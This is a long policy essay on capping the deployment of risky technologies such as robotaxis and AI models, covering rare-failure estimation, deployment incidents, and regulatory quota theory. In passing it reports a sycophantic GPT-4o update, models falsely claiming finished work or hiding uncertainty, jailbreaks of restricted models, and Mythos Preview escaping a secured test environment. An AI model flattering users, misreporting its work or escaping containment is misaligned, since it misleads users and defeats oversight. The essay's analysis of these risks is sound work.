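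Outsiders usually can't see a model's weights or internal signals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives extremely long replies, which waste computing power, using only prompts and the replies to them. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the tenth that produced the longest replies, and varies those prompts to create a new batch whose replies are all at least as long as the shortest one kept. It then repeats the process. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, three rounds narrowed the prompts to the most extreme 1 in 1,000. About a third of the last batch produced replies of 20,000 tokens (word fragments) or more, so the estimate was roughly 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 requests, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply.

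That estimate applies only to the random prompts, which the method creates by turning random numbers into strings of tokens. When Eshra and colleagues used a different model to create the prompts, some estimates changed by a factor of up to 100. They say the results do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method is better suited to comparing models on the same prompts.

Anyone using these methods still has to decide whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate the failure rate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared ways of estimating rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Some methods often found no failures and returned zero. Another tended to overestimate, but scored best when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. A regulator deciding whether to allow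 a wide release would probably choose that method, but a developer choosing which of many faults to fix might prefer one with less bias.

### What still needs real users

One reason OpenAI gave for the GPT-5.6 preview was to find out whether the new safeguards would block legitimate work. Replay could have answered much of that question. A developer can run new safeguards on a million old conversations and count the wrongful blocks without giving anybody early access, and those conversations would cover far more kinds of work than 20 companies do. However, the published study left out business accounts, Codex and the API, where much professional security work probably takes place. To test those uses, OpenAI would need its business customers' permission to replay their conversations, and many customers might refuse.

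OpenAI's method also stops after one reply, so it can't show what the user does next. It might show that a model gives bad medical advice in 1 of every 50,000 replies, but not how many people follow the advice or whether a doctor corrects it in time. Finding that out requires tracking real users, as medicines regulators do after they approve a drug. Only real use produces the requests that nobody thought of making to a weaker model.

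The digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents both in simulation and with live customers. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), its teams can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. Nubank still bases its deployment decisions on live evaluation with customers, because the simulated tools return invented responses.

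Replay also requires old conversations from people who used a previous model, so a company launching its first product has nothing to replay. If regulators accepted replay as a reason for a higher cap, they would favour companies that already have many users.

### Who has the conversations

Developers can run better simulations than regulators because they hold the usage data, which they usually can't share for privacy reasons. OpenAI tested how well outsiders could do with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and come from people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5-series models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. When they used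 WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

That is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the work companies now give AI agents. Outsiders also can't normally read a model's private reasoning. Without it, forecasts became only slightly worse on average, but errors about whether a model was hiding its uncertainty roughly tripled.

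Public data let outsiders compare different companies' models, which the companies can't easily do themselves because they don't share their users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers. Their ranking of 11 of these models was almost identical to one based on Petri, Anthropic's testing tool. They caution that both rankings may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than rare, serious ones. The responses were also graded by an OpenAI model, which may have favoured other OpenAI models.

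Only OpenAI could check the accuracy of the WildChat forecasts, because doing so required the real rates from its private data. A regulator using WildChat on another company's models would not know whether the typical error was a factor of two or twenty unless that company made the same comparison. The regulator could instead require a developer to submit replay forecasts before release and the real rates a few weeks later. Large errors would then be hard to hide, although the regulator would still depend on the developer's grader and choice of conversations.

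## What limited exposure misses

More miles, patients or replayed conversations make the estimate of a failure rate more precise. They don't help if the deployment never encounters the conditions that cause a failure, ends before the harm appears or records the wrong thing.

### Selected roads and selected users

Operators choose where to start, and a fault that appears only in a condition missing from those places goes untested. If a share q of n accident-free miles involves the condition, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(n × q) on the accident rate in that condition, rather than 3/n.

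Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a flood accident, and one mile in a million is on a flooded road. The fleet has driven only 100 flooded miles, so the upper bound on its flood accident rate is 3 per 100 flooded miles. In a city where flooding is a hundred times as common, that bound would allow up to 3 flood accidents per million miles. Human-driven vehicles have about 0.93 injury crashes of all kinds over the same distance.

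Waymo had probably driven more than 200 million driverless miles when it discovered a fault of this sort. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, which was empty, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and kept going. Navarro and Clayton's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood washed it into a creek. All 3,791 of Waymo's vehicles capable of driverless operation had the same defect, which another 100 million miles on dry streets would not have revealed.

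Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent fix. A regulator could limit a fleet from the start to conditions in which it has a record, and require supervised tests in harder conditions before it expands. But such a limit covers only the conditions somebody has thought to list.

Early users of AI models are selected too. A vetted company has a reputation to lose and little reason to attack the safeguards, so the GPT-5.6 partners could reveal little about misuse. Jones and colleagues note that data from a small beta test can make a developer's test requests more realistic, but can't account for changes over time.

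The remedy is to recruit people to attack the model. The Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards worked for one of Anthropic's trusted partners, so a vetted company can find such weaknesses if it tries. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers can submit possible jailbreaks. The programme reaches people who would not be on any list of partners, but only those willing to report what they find.

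### Failures that need many cars at once

Stopping when the software is unsure is usually safe for a single driverless car, but not when hundreds do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and they wait until they get it.

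This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Answers came late, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In over 96 percent of these, the car drove on by itself, and Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold,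 according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who helped propose positive trust balance, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Waymo could not help so many cars at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by the time a larger fleet met a larger power cut and the precaution helped cause the jam.

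Simple arithmetic shows why a small fleet might never reveal this. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars (Waymo 2026). Suppose, using invented times, that each check takes an assistant half a minute and that in a blackout a car needs one after every two minutes of driving. Seventy assistants can handle 140 checks a minute. A hundred cars would request about 40, so they would rarely wait for an assistant. The assistants reach their limit at about 350 cars. With 800 cars, each car gets a check only every 5.7 minutes and spends 3.7 of those minutes standing still.

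A fleet capped at 100 cars could get through many blackouts without jamming if it had all 70 assistants. With only two or three, the same ratio of assistants to cars as in the full fleet, it would jam almost immediately. A regulator can therefore test for this failure without allowing a large fleet, by requiring a drill with few assistants or by sending a flood of simulated requests to the operator's control room. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, Koopman argued that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake.

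Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer of them. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order cars out of an area.

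A mass stoppage in Wuhan led Chinese regulators to freeze the size of robotaxi fleets. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the city's streets. Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the cars. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger who was stranded on an elevated ring road and whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system. If he is right, one fault could stop every car that depended on that system, however well each one drove.

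The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that regulators stopped issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles in April. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities, which in effect capped fleets nationally at their existing sizes. Regulators also told local governments to review safety, and Baidu's Wuhan service closed during the investigation.

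The industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports. Baidu's service returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mostly on simpler suburban roads, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). As of early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause of the stoppage. Using quieter roads reduces the harm from another mass stoppage, but not its likelihood if the cause was a failure in the central system.

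### When users like the harmful version

In April 2025 OpenAI A/B tested an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. It was also markedly more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

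OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good too. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. Although OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, its release process had no test for it. The company launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

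A larger A/B test would probably have made the mistake more likely, because it would have measured users' preferences more accurately, and preference is a poor measure of the harm from sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. If 52 percent of users preferred the sycophantic version of a model, that version would win a majority about 62 percent of the time in a test with 100 users, and almost every time in a test with 10,000.

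After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing by experts
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers give direct feedback before launch
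- announce even subtle updates and explain the known limitations of each one.

The first change probably matters most, because a few testers had noticed something that did not show up in the ratings. Its drawback is that a company that lets vague concerns like theirs stop a release will sometimes hold back a harmless update.

### Harms slower than the trial

OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Emotional dependence on a chatbot might take months to develop, so a test lasting a few days would miss it. People's reasons for using a chatbot can also change. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Even a careful trial when GPT-4o was released in May 2024 would therefore have included fewer of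 these conversations.

How much a trial can reveal about a slow harm depends on when its users start. Suppose that people join at a steady rate during a two-year trial, and that a harm appears only after 18 months of use. Only those who join in the first six months will use the product for long enough, and on average they will spend just three months past that point. If D is the length of the trial and L is the delay before the harm appears, the share of all use that can reveal the harm is

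(1 − L/D)²

which here is one-sixteenth. If everybody started on the first day, the share would be 1 − L/D, or one-quarter. If the harm took 25 months to appear, the share would be zero with a thousand users or a million.

The skin gel ingenol mebutate is a documented case of harm that short trials can miss, because its trials lasted three days and the cancers grew slowly. The harm from the first rotavirus vaccine was much easier to detect in a short trial because it usually appeared within a week of a dose.

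A regulator can enrol the first users early and keep following them, along with a comparison group, after the cap rises. It can also look for early signs of a delayed harm, if good evidence links those signs to what happens later. Even with both methods, it must still choose between keeping the cap until the harm has had time to appear and exposing more people before the results are in. Frequent software changes make delayed harms from AI models harder to study, since the version that caused a harm may be gone by the time anyone notices it. Researchers therefore need to follow the same people from one version to the next and record which versions they used.

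### When one event is enough

Suppose a regulator cuts a product's users by 99 percent, from 100,000 to 1,000. The table shows the effect over a year for four invented cases.

| Harm | With 100,000 users | With 1,000 users | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: one injury per 100 users | 1,000 injuries | 10 injuries | 99% |
| Single event: each user has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing it | 9.5% chance | 0.1% chance | 99% |
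| Single event: each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it | nearly 100% chance | 63% chance | 37% |
| Single event: 1 in 1,000,000 per user, plus a 5% chance from theft or the developer's own use | 14% chance | 5.1% chance | 64% |

The cap works well in the second case, because the event would be unlikely even with 100,000 users, but not in the third. The last case includes a risk that doesn't depend on the number of customers. If c is that risk, p is the chance that any one user causes the event and n is the number of users, the total probability is

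1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

However few users the regulator allows, the total can't fall below c.

People outside a restricted release can still gain access to the model, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited the model to over 40 technology companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. They kept using it, though not for cybersecurity purposes, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside vendors, a route that a limit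 on partner companies does not cover. A model can also pose risks while only its developer is using it. Security Boulevard reported that Mythos Preview escaped a secured test environment during pre-release evaluations.

Limits can still help against single-event harm, because fewer users make fewer attempts and the first success is likely to come later. In the table's third case, the average wait for that success would be about four days with 100,000 users and about a year with 1,000. The event may still happen, but a year gives defenders time to repair a lot of software. Mythos Preview was given to selected partners first for this purpose.

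A small group is also easier to watch. Suppose an attacker keeps trying to get past a model's safeguards, with a 1 percent chance of success each time. If the developer notices 10 percent of the failed attempts and cuts off access at once, the attacker has about a 9 percent chance of succeeding first. If the same staff have to watch many more users and notice only 1 percent of failures, the attacker's chance rises to about 50 percent.

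This defence of caps holds if the danger comes mainly through customers, attackers usually fail several times before they succeed, and the developer can spot those failures and cut off access in time. Somebody also has to use the extra time to fix the weakness. The defence doesn't hold if somebody steals a copy of the model and runs it where the developer can't see or stop it. Protecting against theft requires securing the model's weights and checking which employees and suppliers can reach them. The developer also has to monitor its own use of the model, which may begin months before the first customer gets access.

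## When a cap is the right instrument and how it should be raised

A regulator can restrain a risky product by capping its quantity or by charging for each unit. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does less damage when the regulator misjudges what the product is worth to its maker.

Suppose each additional vehicle brings the developer a little less than the one before and does a little more harm. Let b be the rate at which the gain falls and h the rate at which the harm rises. If every vehicle turns out to be worth more than the regulator thought, a cap keeps the fleet too small, while a charge lets it grow too large. The loss depends on the square of the error in fleet size, and if gain and harm both follow straight lines,

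loss under a charge ÷ loss under a cap = (h/b)²

The charge loses nine times as much as the cap if harm rises three times as steeply as the gain falls, and a ninth as much if harm rises a third as steeply. Greenhouse gases are the usual example of harm that rises slowly, because one year's emissions add little to the stock already in the air. Newell and Pizer estimated in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on them brings several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. Weitzman (2019) found in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that the comparison of slopes still works when several governments regulate harms that cross their borders, provided their uncertainties are independent.

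By this test, ordinary road crashes are a poor reason for a cap. Each additional car adds the same expected harm, so h is zero and a charge equal to that harm would be better. A cap suits harm that rises suddenly, such as the traffic jam that forms when a blackout produces more requests for help than the remote assistants can answer.

The formula doesn't fit harm that comes from a single event. If a modest number of customers is enough to make a disaster almost certain, an intermediate cap gives up most of the benefit while leaving most of the danger. The sensible choices are then to allow very few customers, or to set no cap and put the effort into other safeguards.

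Weitzman's comparison also concerns a regulator who doesn't know how much the developer gains. But with a new technology, the regulator is mainly unsure about the harm, which the developer often understands better.

### A quota when the developer knows more

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model this situation. A technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator initially agree on the odds. The developer decides how far to take it, for example how many units to deploy or how large a model to train. The developer learns privately about the danger as it goes and can stop at any point, but it can't undo what it has done. Whatever the belief about the danger, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm.

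The regulator announces in advance what the developer must pay at each level of development. It doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how fast, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the payment scheme whose worst result, over every possible way of learning, is as good as possible. The answer has two parts:

- a fixed fee for taking part, equal to what the developer expects to gain by going all the way to the quota, judged on the initial odds
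- a hard quota, at the level where the combined expected payoff of developer and regulator is highest on those same odds.

The fee is fixed because a per-unit charge could make the developer stop early even when the technology is good. Without that charge, the developer stops only when it learns something bad enough to deter it. The regulator would want to stop then too, because the developer is the keener of the two to deploy.

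The quota addresses what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the developer is hopeful enough to continue but the regulator, with the same belief about the risk, would stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company deploys a product in equal steps. If the product is safe, each step is worth 1 to the company and 1 to society. If it is harmful, step k costs society 3k, of which the company pays only k. Ignoring what the next step might teach, the company should go ahead if the chance that the product is harmful is below 1/(k + 1), but the regulator would agree only if it is below 1/(3k + 1).

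| Step | Chance that the product is harmful, with no disaster so far | Company stops if the chance is above | Regulator would stop if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| 4 | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| 8 | 9% | 11% | 4% |

The company reasonably grows more confident at each step, since about 60 percent of harmful products would have been detected by step 8. But the stakes grow faster than its confidence, and the regulator would have stopped after the first step.

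Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, without a quota, the worst case is one in which bad news arrives just often enough that the developer takes its absence as a reason to continue. In some of their examples, the regulator's loss grows without limit as the possible scale of the technology increases. A charge that rises steeply enough also protects the regulator, and a hard quota is the extreme case of such a charge.

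The quota's drawback is that it also stops a developer with excellent private evidence of safety. The regulator can't make an exception for that developer without also letting through one who is only weakly optimistic. In an extension of the model where the regulator also learns, the best quota changes only with what the regulator has learned. The regulator should therefore not raise a company's cap because the company says its cars are safe, but it may raise the cap based on crash reports and mileage it can check.

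### What the quota model leaves out

The model has one developer, so it can't show what happens when a capped company loses customers to an uncapped rival or moves abroad. It also treats deployment as irreversible, which fairly describes published model weights, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in an evening. The model counts the fee as a benefit to the regulator, which pushes the quota above the level that would be set for safety alone. If the revenue matters little to the regulator, the quota should be close to the regulator's preferred level.

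The strongest assumption is that the regulator should focus on the worst case. A regulator with good reason to think developers will learn quickly and clearly might do better on average with a looser rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that the best rule for a realistic set of beliefs is practically impossible to compute. That is a reason to use simple quotas, but it doesn't prove that a particular quota is close to ideal.

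Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), adds time. People learn both by using a technology more and by waiting, since some side effects take months to appear. The rule that does best in the worst case is now a ceiling for each date, set at the level of use the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. The developer is free to go slower. When it does, it keeps open the option of stopping at a lower level, which also benefits the regulator.

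Among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, this is also the only one that a regulator would still want to follow later, whatever had happened in the meantime. Other rules might work only if the developer believed the regulator would stick to them, and a developer who doubted that could change its behaviour to influence the next rule. The federal vehicle exemption looks like a speed limit, but unlike the ceiling in the model, its ceiling does not change with the evidence.

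### Learning by waiting and learning by use

How slowly a technology should spread depends heavily on whether a regulator learns more by waiting or by watching people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that waiting is enough. In their model, a new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, and if it does, some industries that have adopted it can't go back. As long as nothing happens, the belief μ that a disaster will come falls at the rate

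dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ sets how soon a disaster would arrive if one were coming. The number of industries using the technology doesn't appear in the equation, so society learns as fast with one industry as with all of them. Slow adoption then costs some output but no information.

In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and any disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the technology can't switch back. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, it should take about 40 years to reach every industry. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, it should take almost 60. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly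 because the damage grows with its abilities, and because a delay matters less when the gains to come are large.

Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a regulatory sandbox, which restricts the kind of use rather than the quantity. Industries where the technology could do little harm may use it freely, and the others have to wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this is always better than leaving companies alone, as long as companies bear less than the full damage.

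Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. There are two periods, and if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of full adoption in that period. With no adoption there is no news. Let b be the benefit of full adoption for one period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the initial chance of harm and δ the weight on the second period. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is worthwhile when

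μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff calculation gives a plus.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is about 39 percent. A regulator who could learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. If the chance is between 25 and 39 percent, the expected payoff in the first period is negative, but what the regulator learns is worth the loss.

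The table applies Gans's model to these numbers. It gives the best level of adoption in the first period, as a share of full adoption, for a regulator who initially puts the chance of harm at 20 percent and for one who puts it at 27 percent. In the last row, laboratory tests have a 50 percent chance of exposing a harmful technology, whether or not anybody uses it.

| How the regulator learns | 20%, reversible | 20%, irreversible | 27%, reversible | 27%, irreversible |
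|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| From use | 100% | 69% | 100% | 45% |
| From laboratory tests | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two papers reach different conclusions mostly because they assume regulators learn about harm in different ways. If tests can reveal the harm and adoption is irreversible, even the more hopeful regulator should wait. If only use can reveal it, both regulators should allow some deployment. A partial cap is best only in this second case, and only when deployment is hard to undo. If it is easy to undo, they should open the whole market.

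Both kinds of learning occur in practice. Outside testers found the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 without any customers, so limiting the number of customers did little to reduce what was learned about attacks. No laboratory test would have revealed that Waymo's cars could jam a city during a power cut, although a drill might have. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments to find harms early enough to limit the damage, rather than a pause in AI development.

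Gans's model assumes that twice the use gives twice the chance of discovering harm, so it probably overstates how much we learn from wide adoption. The first part of a deployment often provides the most information. A fleet of 2,500 cars can reveal a doubled injury-crash rate in about four weeks. Having 25,000 cars could cut that to three days, but few regulators would act fast enough to benefit from the difference.

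### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known estimate of what delay costs comes from Kalra and Groves at RAND. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two imagined futures for the United States:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
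| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast people would buy self-driving cars, how fast the cars would improve and how much people would drive. In most of them, early release saved more lives in the short run. According to the abstract of RAND's full report, *The Enemy of Good*, waiting led at best to a similar number of deaths in the long run.

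RAND explains that the model's user supplies the pace of sales and improvement and the model calculates the resulting deaths, so these results are not forecasts. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, whatever the regulations. RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, the delivery-vehicle company that later received the first federal exemption, and says he had no influence on the work.

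The case for early release depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving a great deal. The report's abstract says that waiting could come close to early release only if the cars improved rapidly without being widely deployed, which the report treats as implausible. Such improvement has since become much more plausible. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) cites Waymo's report of 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, achieved with a fleet of a few thousand cars in selected cities. This weakens the case for releasing a car that is barely better than a human driver in order to improve it, but strengthens the case for not holding back a good one, since the improvement has already happened.

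Suppose that robotaxis halve the death rate and replace miles that people would have driven. If each covers 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 90,000 would prevent about 25 deaths a year, while a fleet of 2,500 would prevent fewer than one. Keeping a cap after evidence shows that robotaxis are safer therefore allows preventable deaths, though far fewer than RAND's totals, which assume that the cars take over most driving.

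A regulator would also have trouble applying RAND's early-release rule. If a car caused 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, it would take about 54 billion miles of driving to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached the required level of safety. Kalra also warned that public anger over one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought cars should probably be released when their safety was somewhere between slightly better than that of human drivers and nearly perfect.

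People may care about more than total deaths. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives the hypothetical example of robotaxis that save 30,000 lives overall but kill 10,000 school children by breaking traffic laws. The example is extreme, but it is a fair objection to a rule based only on net deaths.

### Thresholds, expiry dates and discretion

A regulator should raise a cap based on what the first units show, because a cap that never rises eventually does more harm than good and a fixed schedule ignores that evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, and after a trial either release the product or withdraw it. The paper finds that a tax can't achieve the same result, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe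 what each one believes. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) likewise describes the exit from a trial as something to design along with the entry conditions.

An automatic threshold raises or lowers the cap when a measured result crosses a published line. Because the line is published, companies know what they have to achieve and officials can't quietly change it. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* proposes such a line for self-driving cars. Their rates of deaths, injuries and crashes would have to average a tenth of the rates for human drivers, and they could not be worse than human drivers in any setting where they are allowed to operate, however good their average.

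A small fleet, however, would hardly ever meet this standard if it were the exit rule. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet's death rate is a tenth of the human rate takes about 2.75 billion miles without a death, which 2,500 cars would need 22 years to drive. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would also fall short. A regulator has to check that a fleet of the permitted size could pass within a reasonable time if it is as good as hoped, because otherwise the cap is in effect a ban on growth.

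Thresholds also cover only what somebody decided to count. A fleet could meet a limit on injury crashes while delaying ambulances. A company might also improve its average by driving more miles in easy conditions.

An expiry date sets a deadline for a decision, and its most important feature is what happens if nobody decides in time. If the cap lapses, the company has little reason to hurry with its data and may gain from delay, whereas it has a strong reason to report on time if its permission lapses instead. The late confirmatory trials for medicines show the delays that can result when permission continues by default. But letting permission lapse can be hard on users who depend on the product, and the regulator may be reluctant to enforce it.

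Discretion lets officials respond to events that no threshold covers, such as a car driving into a flood. It also exposes them to lobbying and makes it hard for a company to plan a factory. A reasonable combination would tighten the cap automatically when a serious warning line is crossed, and raise it only after a review with a deadline. The size of each increase could follow the confidence horizon, so that evidence from the smaller fleet supports the larger one.

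### Looking at the data more than once

Regulators will want to check the results as they arrive, but each check is another chance to be misled. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers, and an official tests for a difference at the 5 percent level. A single test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding one. With 5 equally spaced tests of the growing record, the chance of at least one such error is about 14 percent. With 10 it is about 19 percent, and with 50, roughly weekly checks for a year, about 32 percent. The official might therefore tighten the cap on a safe fleet or raise it because of a lucky month.

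One remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. For an overall error rate of 5 percent with five looks, the Pocock method uses a significance level of about 1.6 percent every time. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts at about 0.0005 percent and relaxes to about 4 percent at the last look. Its early strictness suits a decision to raise a cap, because an early run of good luck will hardly ever be enough to justify the increase. It is less suitable for spotting danger, where the regulator wants to react early.

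Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, allows a look after every crash. It compares how well two hypotheses explain the record. Take a fleet that is either as safe as human drivers or twice as dangerous, and let E be the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. If x crashes have happened, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

x × ln 2 − E

To keep both kinds of error near 5 percent, the regulator acts when this reaches ln 19, about 2.94, in either direction. Dividing by ln 2 gives a simple rule:

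- raise the cap if x is at most 1.44E − 4.25
- tighten it if x is at least 1.44E + 4.25
- otherwise keep it and continue counting.

| Crashes expected from human drivers | Miles, for injury crashes | Raise the cap at | Tighten the cap at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 million | 2 or fewer | 12 or more |
| 10 | 10.8 million | 10 or fewer | 19 or more |
| 20 | 21.5 million | 24 or fewer | 34 or more |

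With no crashes at all, the regulator could raise the cap once E reached 2.94, almost exactly the 3 given by the rule of three. On average, the test needs about half as much driving as a single test with the same error rates. A fleet slightly worse than human drivers could still pass, because the test only guards against a doubling of the crash rate. The calculation also assumes that crashes are independent and the software doesn't change, so the regulator needs a rule for software updates before counting starts.

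### Chemicals: tests that grow with tonnage

Chemicals law has tied permitted quantity to evidence for decades. Under the European Union's REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data, and more data are required as the tonnage grows. The table lists some of the main additions at each level.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main additions |
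|---|---|
| 1 or more | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, short-term poisoning, effects on water fleas and algae |
| 10 or more | A 28-day animal study, screening for effects on reproduction, short-term effects on fish, an assessment of safe use |
| 100 or more | A 90-day animal study, effects on the unborn, long-term effects on water life |
| 1,000 or more | A fuller study of reproduction, effects on the unborn in a second species, sometimes a cancer study |

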